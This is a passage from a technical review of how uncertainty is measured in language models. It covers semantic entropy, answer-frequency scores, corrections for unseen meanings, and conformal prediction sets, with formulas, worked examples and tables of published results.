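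Every response was a possible outcome of its task, but the models gave their responses too high a probability throughout. Both models answered "heads" in all ten runs of the coin flip and 4 in all ten runs of the die roll. Asking for a fair or random result usually brought GPT-4.1's probabilities closer to the true odds, but it moved DeepSeek-Chat's further away in four of the ten tasks. In one of those, drawing a playing card, DeepSeek-Chat gave the seven of hearts a probability of nearly 1. In separate conversations, though, both models described the correct odds. An earlier study by Lovering and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when the prompt supplied the odds, for example by listing how many red and blue marbles were in a bag.

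These results confirm in practice Wagner and Abend's biased-coin argument that a token probability need not be the probability of the event the token describes. They don't show that the models are overconfident about facts. Either side of the coin is an acceptable reply to "flip a coin", so 0.999 is well calibrated as the probability that "heads" is an acceptable answer, though it is too high by about 0.5 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads.

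The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. Each prompt was run only five times, and some answers, such as a card's name, take several tokens, for which the services don't report the probabilities of all the alternatives. Chance is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek-Chat rolled a 4 in all five runs of the plain die prompt. The average token probability was 0.3, so five fours in a row should happen at most about once in 400 sets of five runs. Either the service does not sample from the probabilities it reports, or the average includes tokens other than the number.

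## What does disagreement among sampled answers measure?

If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, that answer is more likely to be right than if its answers keep changing. Researchers use this to score confidence on open questions, where the probability of one answer is split among many wordings. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they disagree. The simplest scores need only the text of the answers, so they also work with services that don't report token probabilities.

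### Sampling and grouping

Most of the studies below sample ten answers per question in separate runs, usually at temperature 1. Many also generate one more answer at a temperature near 0, treat it as the model's best guess, and mark only that answer right or wrong.

The usual way to group the answers comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a small entailment model checks. The method puts the question in front of both answers, because "Paris." on its own doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris." It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 answers themselves, and the entailment model matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

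### Answer frequency

Answer frequency is the share of sampled answers that have a given meaning. If a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about a capital city, and six mean Paris, three Lyon and one Rome, the answer frequency of Paris is 0.6. Answer frequency is always between 0 and 1, so its calibration can be checked directly. A later section explains when to expect it to be calibrated.

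Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give an answer. If its probability of answering Paris is 0.6, the share of Paris answers in ten samples has a standard error of 0.15. Choosing the largest group after seeing the sample also pushes the score up. When a model gives two answers with equal probability, the larger group holds 62% of ten samples on average.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, avoid this second problem by generating an answer at temperature 0 and counting how many of ten further samples match it, a score they call sampling repetition. They also tried sampling diversity, which is 1 minus the ratio of different answers to samples. Its scale depends on the sample size, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.67 with three samples and 0.9 with ten.

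### Predictive and semantic entropy

Entropy describes the question as a whole, by measuring how widely the probability spreads over the possible answers. Predictive entropy treats every string $s$ that the model could write as a separate answer:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\ln p(s \mid x) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(s_i \mid x)$$

There are too many strings to list, so the program averages over the $n$ sampled answers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, as on the right. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Like the sequence likelihood, predictive entropy depends on the wording and length of answers.

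Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning $c$ before taking the entropy:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

A program can estimate the probability of each meaning in two ways, by weighting each sampled answer by its sequence likelihood or by counting answers:

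$$\hat p_{\text{likelihood}}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s_i \in c} p(s_i \mid x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid x)} \qquad\qquad \hat p_{\text{count}}(c) = \frac{n_c}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of sampled answers with meaning $c$. In the example, the counts give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. Without grouping by meaning, each of the ten strings counts as a different answer with probability 0.1, and the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. For the likelihood-weighted form, suppose the sequence likelihoods add up to 0.21 for the Paris answers, 0.06 for Lyon and 0.03 for Rome. Dividing by the total of 0.30 gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.80 nats.

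The 2023 paper used a cruder estimate, which averages $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the meanings found and gives rare meanings the same weight as common ones. For two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.20 nats, while the entropy is 0.33 nats. Later work uses the two forms above. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that these give nearly identical probabilities on average. The likelihood-weighted form works better when a very rare meaning appears in a small sample.

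Two samples can have different entropies even when their most common answer has the same frequency. If six of ten answers are Paris and four are Lyon, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If six are Paris and the other four are each a different city, the entropy is 1.23 nats, although the frequency of Paris is still 0.6. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the user sees. If Rome is one of the four other cities in the second sample, the entropy is 1.23 nats whether the user sees Paris, with a frequency of 0.6, or Rome, with a frequency of 0.1.

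### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. It predicted whether an answer was correct better than predictive entropy, P(True) and a measure of word overlap among the samples did, and its lead grew with model size. The method often needed fewer than 20 samples.

A year later, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test. It covered six post-trained versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences without any reference text. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 pairs of model and question set, with ten samples per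 question.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Predictive entropy, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the count-based form did about as well. The trained classifier got worse on question types absent from its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training data.

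Longer texts required an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The count-based form of this entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

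McCabe and colleagues' results cast some doubt on how much the grouping contributes. They compared 11 scores on five newer open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and ranked the scores by how often each had the higher AUROC. Predictive entropy, which doesn't group answers, came third or fourth. Both forms of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were. Length correction may explain part of the reversal, since Farquhar and colleagues applied it to their ungrouped baseline. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that this correction can discard useful information, because longer answers are more often wrong on some datasets.

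### Grouping with embeddings and kernels

The entailment model compares answers in pairs, up to 45 pairs for ten answers, and outputs only a label for each pair. Several newer methods instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Each answer needs only one pass through the embedding model, and simple arithmetic then gives the distances between answers.

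In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) group answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. They chose that threshold with the help of native speakers, because their questions were in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models were far less accurate in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. The difference in accuracy was roughly four to five times as many points as the difference in semantic entropy's AUROC.

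A fixed threshold may not suit every question. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) tests different numbers of groups for each question, rejects any division with a loosely packed group, and picks one whose groups are compact and well separated. Across four models and five datasets, the method had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its margins over entailment-based semantic entropy were often small, such as 0.796 against 0.791 for Falcon 7B on TriviaQA, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each score. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two thresholds for each combination on questions with known answers, an advantage that standard semantic entropy doesn't have. Unless all the embeddings are almost identical, the method considers only divisions into two or more groups, so ten paraphrases of one answer can look like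 disagreement.

McCabe and colleagues compared grouping methods by having a person group GPT-4o mini's answers to questions with several correct answers. The entailment model agreed with that person on 85% of pairs. Embedding methods agreed on 82% with a well-chosen distance threshold and 66% with one that was too loose. Embeddings can therefore replace entailment with little loss of accuracy, but only with a suitable threshold.

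Kernel methods avoid sorting answers into groups. In kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, the program links each pair of answers with a weight. Each direction adds 1 if one answer implies the other, 0.5 if the entailment model finds neither implication nor contradiction, and 0 if they contradict each other. The program turns the weights into a matrix $K$ of similarities, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and computes the von Neumann entropy:

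$$\text{VNE}(K) = -\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

With McCabe and colleagues' settings, the kernel score is 0.54 nats for two answers that imply each other, 0.65 for two that neither imply nor contradict each other, and 0.69 for two that contradict each other. Semantic entropy with equal counts would be 0 for the first pair and 0.69 for each of the others. The kernel score is useful for ranking questions, but it doesn't estimate the entropy of the model's answers, since it isn't 0 even when they fully agree. It shared the top ranks in McCabe and colleagues' comparison, but Raveendran and colleagues' method did better in most of the combinations they tested.

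### Meanings that a small sample misses

Semantic entropy computed from a few samples is too low on average, because meanings that don't appear in the sample add nothing to it. A meaning with a probability of 5% is absent from about 60% of ten-answer samples. With ten samples, the estimate also can't exceed 2.30 nats, although fifty equally likely meanings have an entropy of 3.91 nats. Weighting by likelihood doesn't help, because it still covers only the meanings in the sample.

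A simple remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(k-1)/(2n)$ to the estimate, where $k$ is the number of meanings found. For the Paris example, that is 2/20, or 0.10 nats. Other remedies come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. The Good–Turing method looks at the species seen exactly once. If many sampled answers have a meaning that no other answer shares, the next answer is likely to bring yet another new meaning. With $f_1$ such answers, the estimated probability that the next one is new is $f_1/n$, and the estimated total number of meanings, which McCabe and colleagues call the semantic alphabet size, is

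$$|\hat S| = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

In the example, Rome is the only answer that appears once, so the estimate is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. The formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ, and it returns the observed count when every meaning appears at least twice. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, a soft count of meanings that uses the entailment model's probabilities and not just its labels. They take the larger of the two estimates, or the soft count alone if all the answers differ.

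They then use the result to correct the entropy. Write $\hat p_c$ for the share of answers with meaning $c$:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{c} \frac{\tilde p_c \ln \tilde p_c}{1 - (1 - \tilde p_c)^n}, \qquad \tilde p_c = \frac{k}{|\hat S|}\,\hat p_c$$

The factor $k/|\hat S|$ shrinks the observed shares to reserve some probability for unseen meanings. The formula's denominator is the probability that a meaning with share $\tilde p_c$ appears in the sample. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare meanings that did appear, to account for similar ones that didn't.

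McCabe and colleagues measured the improvement using the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the best available stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, their estimator had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected count in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The error fell from 2.04 to 0.73 for Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, and from 0.09 to 0.06 for Gemma 3 12B on HotpotQA, where the uncorrected estimate was already close.

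McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the total probability of all unseen meanings, the missing mass $m$, in another way. They choose a value of $m$, shrink the observed shares by a factor of $1 - m$, and divide $m$ equally among an estimated number $\nu$ of unseen meanings. The resulting distribution predicts how much probability a new sample of $n$ answers would miss. The right $m$ is the one that predicts itself:

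$$m = \sum_{c} (1-m)\,\hat p_c\,\bigl(1 - (1-m)\,\hat p_c\bigr)^n + m\Bigl(1 - \frac{m}{\nu}\Bigr)^n$$

In the Paris example with one unseen meaning, the solution is about 0.08, compared with Good–Turing's 0.10. SENECA then applies the same entropy formula as before, with $1 - m$ in place of $k/|\hat S|$.

| Estimate for six Paris, three Lyon and one Rome | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Counts without correction | 0.90 |
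| Miller–Madow | 1.00 |
| Alphabet size of 3.3 | 1.06 |
| SENECA with one unseen meaning | 1.05 |

McCabe and Huang first tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions, drawing ten samples from each. When there were more categories than samples, SENECA had the lowest average error for all eight types of distribution. For equally likely categories, its error was 0.49 nats, compared with 1.39 for the uncorrected count.

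Better entropy estimates helped much less with detecting wrong answers. On five models and six sets of questions, SENECA and four older corrections all had a higher average AUROC than either form of semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by at most about 0.0006. A correction that raises the estimates for most questions by similar amounts barely changes their order, and so barely changes AUROC. The soft count of meanings, which is not an entropy, scored best. A variant of SENECA that uses this count came third, behind McCabe and colleagues' corrected entropy. Counting meanings is therefore enough for flagging doubtful answers, and the corrections matter mainly when the entropy value itself is needed.

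### When a model repeats the same error

Disagreement can reveal only errors that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given the same prompt, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer in ten out of ten samples, which produces an answer frequency of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0.

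Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, measured how often consistent answers are wrong under unfavorable conditions. They had Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They sampled 128 answers to each question at temperature 1.5 and split them into 16 groups of eight. The entropy within a group predicted whether its most common answer was right with an AUROC of 0.70, and the Miller–Madow correction made no practical difference. In the quarter of groups with the least disagreement, the most common answer was still wrong 41% of the time. On one engineering question, groups whose most common answer was wrong showed less disagreement than groups whose most common answer was right. A stronger model on easier questions would presumably do better, but more samples would not help in such cases,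 because they would only show more clearly that the model gives the wrong answer most often.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are common enough to be worth catching. Their trained classifier could in principle detect consistent errors too, but semantic entropy beat it, which suggests that a large share of the errors were arbitrary. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have been weak, and it applies to models from 2023.

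Other researchers look for evidence beyond the final answers. Sakai and colleagues compared the reasoning that led to each answer. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong option, but only the six that chose the right one had reasoned in similar ways. A voting method that uses these similarities and the entropies raised overall accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Choosing correctly whenever any of the 16 groups was right would have given 44.7%. McCabe and Huang point to methods from 2026 that slightly change the model's weights or compare its answers with those of other models. These methods can expose an error that one model repeats, unless the altered or additional models share it. They need more computation or access to the model's weights.

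### When the question is ambiguous

A question with two readings can produce two sets of answers even if the model can answer both readings correctly. A clear question can also produce varied answers if it has several correct ones. McCabe and colleagues give the example "Name a continent on Earth". A model that varies its choice among the seven continents has high semantic entropy even though every answer is correct.

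Cole and colleagues tested confidence scores on clear and ambiguous questions, using Google's base model PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The clear questions came from TriviaQA and from the Natural Questions items (real Google searches) that annotators had judged unambiguous. The ambiguous ones came from AmbigQA, in which annotators had written out the possible readings of such searches. For these questions, the prompt's examples showed the model how to state a reading before answering, and an answer counted as correct if it was right under any reading. The table compares sequence likelihood with sampling repetition.

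| Model and questions | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.141 | 0.103 |
| PaLM, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.205 | 0.052 |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.821 | 0.316 | 0.120 |
| Flan-PaLM, Natural Questions | 0.833 | 0.797 | 0.098 | 0.137 |
| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.698 | 0.794 | 0.356 | 0.137 |

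On Natural Questions, likelihood ranked answers slightly better than repetition for both models. On AmbigQA, likelihood's AUROC fell by more than 0.1 and its calibration error at least doubled, while repetition's scores changed little. Flan-PaLM could answer 53% of the AmbigQA questions at 80% accuracy when it answered those with the highest repetition scores, and 27% when it used likelihood scores instead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to likelihood, because the stated readings made the text longer, which lowered its probability for reasons unrelated to the answer.

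Repetition needed few samples to work. For PaLM on AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five and 0.821 with ten.

These results look more favorable than those of Staliūnaitė and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues, who found that uncertainty scores do poorly on ambiguous questions. Cole and colleagues' set-up may explain part of the difference. Once a model has stated its interpretation of a question, ambiguity should cause less variation in its answers. The set-up also accepts any answer that is correct under at least one interpretation, so ambiguity alone seldom makes an answer wrong.

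Even in this set-up, the scores did not show why a model's answers disagreed. When Cole and colleagues used the scores to predict whether annotators had called a question ambiguous, the best was 58% accurate, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". The researchers suggest that ambiguity depends partly on who is asking. Someone who asks where the World Cup will take place usually wants the name of a country, but a fan who lives in that country may want the cities.

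### Temperature and grouping errors

The sampling temperature changes the expected value of every score in this section, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose each answer were a single token, with probabilities of 0.6 for Paris, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Rome at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of Paris to about 0.78, so sampled answers would disagree less often.

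| Temperature | Expected frequency of Paris | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.04 |

At a very low temperature, almost all the samples agree, so there is little disagreement to measure. At a very high temperature, the model makes errors it would otherwise avoid. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature had a significant effect on semantic entropy and on the scores they compared it with, and that the best setting balances variety against accuracy. Answer frequencies from different temperatures are not comparable, so a calibration result at 0.5 is weak evidence about the same model's calibration at 1.

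Grouping errors can also lower the scores by merging different answers or raise them by splitting paraphrases. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If ten answers all mean the same, the program has to recognize nine matches. With 92.7% accuracy on each and independent errors, it would get all nine right only about half the time. Putting just one of the ten answers in the wrong group raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats.

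For short answers, the grouping method seems to matter less than these figures suggest. Cole and colleagues counted two answers as equal only if they matched exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Grouping them with a model trained to recognize equivalent answers did not meaningfully improve calibration. Sentence-length answers are harder to group correctly because they can state the same fact with different amounts of detail.

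## What does the size of a conformal prediction set say?

The scores described so far attach a number to an answer. With a prediction set, the user instead chooses a reliability, such as 90%, and a program returns enough candidate answers to include the correct one that often. A model that needs one answer per question to reach 90% seems more certain than a model that needs three, so researchers use the size of the set as a measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction is the standard way to build such sets. It works with any model and any score, even a badly calibrated one, because it sets the score cutoff using questions with known answers.

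### From scores to sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when the answer $y$ fits the question $x$ poorly in the model's view. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$. The program computes this score for the correct answer to each of $n$ calibration questions. It sorts the $n$ scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold $\hat q$. For an error rate $\alpha$,

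$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate whose score does not exceed the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.08. When a model gives the four options of a new question probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

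The coverage guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked together with the calibration scores. The correct answer enters the set exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general, the coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ if no two scores are equal, and ties can only raise it.

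The argument holds even for a poor model, which gets the same coverage with larger sets. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from one source satisfy this condition, but calibrating on trivia questions and then using the model on medical questions violates it. The model and the score must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration answers.

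The 90% coverage is an average over calibration samples as well as over questions. Coverage varies between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for samples of 99 questions and about 0.4 points for samples of 5,000. With fewer than nine calibration questions, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 90% coverage is to include every option.

### The LAC and APS scores

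The score in the example, 1 minus the probability of the option, is called LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier). If the model's probabilities are correct, LAC gives the smallest possible sets on average. But it applies one cutoff to every question, so a hard question with twenty options at a probability of 0.05 each gets an empty set.

APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the option in question:

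$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{y' :\; p(y' \mid x)\, \ge\, p(y \mid x)} p(y' \mid x)$$

In the example, the four options have APS scores of 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00. With an APS threshold of 0.95, the set again contains two options. APS adapts better to hard questions than LAC, but its sets are larger on average. Some versions count only a random fraction of the option's own probability, which stops the coverage from exceeding its target.

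### When a model is confidently wrong

Polarization can make the size of these sets depend on a single calibration question. Suppose that, on every four-option question, a model gives its choice a probability of 0.997 and each other option 0.001. The LAC score of the correct answer is then 0.003 when the model is right and 0.999 when it is wrong. If the model gets nine of the 99 calibration questions wrong, the threshold (the 90th smallest score) is 0.003 and every set contains one option. If it gets ten wrong, the threshold is 0.999, which every option meets, so every set contains all four.

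Real models assign a range of low probabilities, so their sets grow less abruptly. But once the share of errors exceeds 10%, the threshold depends on how much probability the model gave the correct answer in the cases it got wrong, which can be very little for a polarized model.

A calibrated model with the same accuracy needs far smaller sets. Suppose it gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 on 60% of questions. On the rest, it gives 0.60 to its first choice and 0.35 to its second. It is right 81% of the time. Its sets contain one option for the easier questions and two for the harder ones, so they average 1.4 options and include the correct answer 95% of the time. The polarized model with 19 errors in 99 is also right 81% of the time, but its sets average 4 options.

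*Position*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the 2025 critique with the same short title, counts this growth as an advantage. Measures based only on a model's own outputs can miss a confident error, but a fixed coverage target forces the sets to expand until they include the correct answer. This advantage applies to the model as a whole, but set size doesn't identify which confident answers are wrong, because the polarized model's sets are just as large when its first choice is right.

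### Comparing models by set size

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used set size to compare nine open models or model families. The five tasks, with 10,000 questions each, were MMLU, HellaSwag, reading comprehension, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. Every question had four options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above". They used half the questions for calibration, set the error rate to 10%, and averaged the results over LAC and APS and over three prompts. The table gives the averages over the five tasks for models with 6 to 14 billion parameters.

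| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 74.0% | 92.9% | 2.17 |
| Yi 6B | 69.0% | 92.1% | 2.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.7% | 92.4% | 2.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 91.8% | 2.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.4% | 91.6% | 2.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 2.63 |
| InternLM 7B | 49.3% | 91.0% | 3.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.5% | 90.5% | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.9% | 90.5% | 3.13 |
| MPT 7B | 27.2% | 90.2% | 3.57 |
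| Falcon 7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 3.75 |

A model that guesses among the four ordinary options needs prediction sets averaging 3.6 options to reach 90% coverage, so MPT and Falcon did about as well as guessing.

Ye and colleagues emphasize that a more accurate model can have larger sets. In these averages, however, only InternLM departs from the pattern of more accurate models having smaller sets. Their examples from single tasks often involve small differences in set size. On the dialogue task, InternLM was right 43.7% of the time and MPT 24.4%, but their set sizes were 3.63 and 3.59.

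Another of their examples shows how much the score itself can add to set size. On HellaSwag, Qwen 14B was more accurate than Yi 6B (91.0% against 76.5%) but had larger sets (2.02 options against 1.88). Qwen's first choice alone would have met the 90% coverage target, so one option per question would have been enough. Its sets contained the correct answer 95.3% of the time, which is too far above the target to be chance with 5,000 calibration questions. The extra options probably came from APS, which tends to overshoot the target when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option.

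Ye and colleagues found that instruction tuning enlarged the prediction sets of Llama 2 at all three sizes they tested, whether the chat models used their own chat format or the base model's plain format. The increase was largest with the chat format. With the plain format, the 7B and 13B chat models had larger sets than their base versions despite being more accurate, so lower accuracy can't explain the increase. Polarization could explain it, because these models answered far more than 10% of questions wrongly, but the experiment didn't test for this. In the chat format, an option letter's probability may also poorly predict the model's eventual reply, as Wang and colleagues found with first-token answers.

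The Llama 2 models all date from 2023, and later work building on this benchmark mostly addresses other questions. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to systems that look up documents before answering. Higher accuracy often went with smaller sets, but not when the retrieved documents were irrelevant or noisy. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) tested models that process both images and text, and found that larger models had smaller sets.

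Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, reused all five datasets and added two medical ones. They found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change its prediction set, so they trained a small classifier on the language model's internal activations and averaged its predictions over several paraphrases. The resulting sets were up to four times smaller than sets built from the raw option probabilities, and coverage was generally near the target. Most of the reduction came from the classifier. Because the language model was the same in both cases, much of the size of the original sets depended on how well the option probabilities reflected the information in the model's activations, and not only on what that information was.

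### Sets of next tokens

A prediction set can also contain candidates for the next token, drawn from the whole vocabulary. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tried this with Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The model had to predict the first token of the answer to a question about a short passage. Standard APS reached 91.2% coverage, but its sets averaged 847 tokens. The APS threshold was 0.985, and the last few percent of the probability were spread over hundreds of unlikely tokens.

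The paper's own method first removes control tokens and all tokens that never received a probability above 0.00001 on a separate set of examples. It then sharpens the distribution with a temperature of 0.1. The average prediction set shrank to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage.

Some of the figures behind this result are hard to explain. With the low temperature but the full vocabulary, coverage was only 76.4%. Conformal prediction should give about 90% at any fixed temperature, and the gap is too large to be chance with 3,000 calibration examples and 2,000 test examples. Removing tokens alone cut the average set size from 847 to 142. Yet an average input had about 3,200 tokens with probabilities above 0.00001, so few of the 847 most probable ones should have been eligible for removal. Kotla and Kotla also chose the temperature on the same data they used to set the threshold, so the coverage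 guarantee does not apply. The figure of 4.3 therefore needs independent replication.

Even a small token set may reflect uncertainty about wording more than about facts. For "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three begin longer completions of the sentence, and none names another city.

### Sets of open-ended answers

An open question has no list of options, so the program must first produce candidates. It typically samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and scores each distinct answer as 1 minus its frequency among the samples. It then keeps the answers whose scores are within the threshold. If the correct answer is not among the samples, no threshold can put it in the set.

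Ye and colleagues ran into this problem on TriviaQA. With 20 sampled answers per question and a 90% target, coverage ranged from 76.5% for Falcon 7B to 88.9% for Qwen 72B. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, split the failures into two parts:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{not sampled}) + P(\text{sampled}) \times P(\text{filtered out} \mid \text{sampled})$$

Hu and colleagues estimate the probability that the model samples no correct answer from the share of calibration questions on which this happens, with a small correction for the number of questions. To calibrate the filtering threshold, they score the reference answer to every calibration question, including those for which the model never produced it. Older methods dropped such questions, which left an easier set than the one the model would face in use. The guarantee for the filtering also requires that the scores of correct sampled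 answers behave like the scores of reference answers.

The chance of never sampling a correct answer depends heavily on how strictly the program marks answers. Hu and colleagues accepted an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was high enough. The table gives the share of TriviaQA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced no acceptable answer.

| Required similarity | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
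|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |

With 20 samples, a guarantee of 90% coverage overall would leave about 2.4 percentage points for filtering errors under the strictest of these rules and 9.6 under the loosest. Under the loosest rule, however, coverage would include answers that only roughly resemble the reference.

Quach and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with conformal language modeling. Their program samples answers until calibrated stopping rules indicate that the set is complete. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out that this method and its successors can't reach a coverage level above the model's accuracy within a few samples. *Quantifying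 and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the approach to sets that must include a correct answer supported by valid reasoning. If no combination of thresholds meets the target, the procedure abstains.

Noorani and colleagues make every coverage level reachable by adding an artificial candidate called "Everything Else", which stands for all answers that the model has not produced. A set with this candidate always contains the correct answer but is almost uninformative, so they try to include it as rarely as possible. Whether to include it depends on the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples. Noorani and colleagues estimate this probability with the Good–Turing method, which also underlies McCabe and colleagues' count of unseen meanings. The program stops sampling when another sample would barely reduce the missing mass.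 In tests with two language models on three open-ended tasks, the method produced far fewer uninformative sets than earlier methods.

Noorani and colleagues derive these rules for an ideal model whose samples follow the true distribution of answers. Calibration maintains coverage for a real model, but it can't correct the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, which is zero whenever all the samples agree, even on a wrong answer. If the samples all agree on a wrong answer for more than 10% of questions, the program can reach 90% coverage only by adding "Everything Else" to some sets that look completely certain.

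A program can also give up on sets and decide only whether to answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, calibrate a threshold so that the model answers a chosen share $1-\alpha$ of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. They then derive a lower limit for the accuracy of the answers it gives:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

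$c$ is the number of calibration questions the model gets right, and $1-\beta$ is a slightly cautious estimate of the share of correct answers that fall within the threshold. Suppose the model gets 60 of 99 calibration questions right and is meant to answer half of all questions. If 42 of the 50 calibration answers within the threshold are correct, $1-\beta$ is 42/61, or 0.69, and the limit is 0.82. The formula uses the observed accuracy $c/n$ as if it were the true accuracy, so the limit is uncertain when there are few calibration questions.

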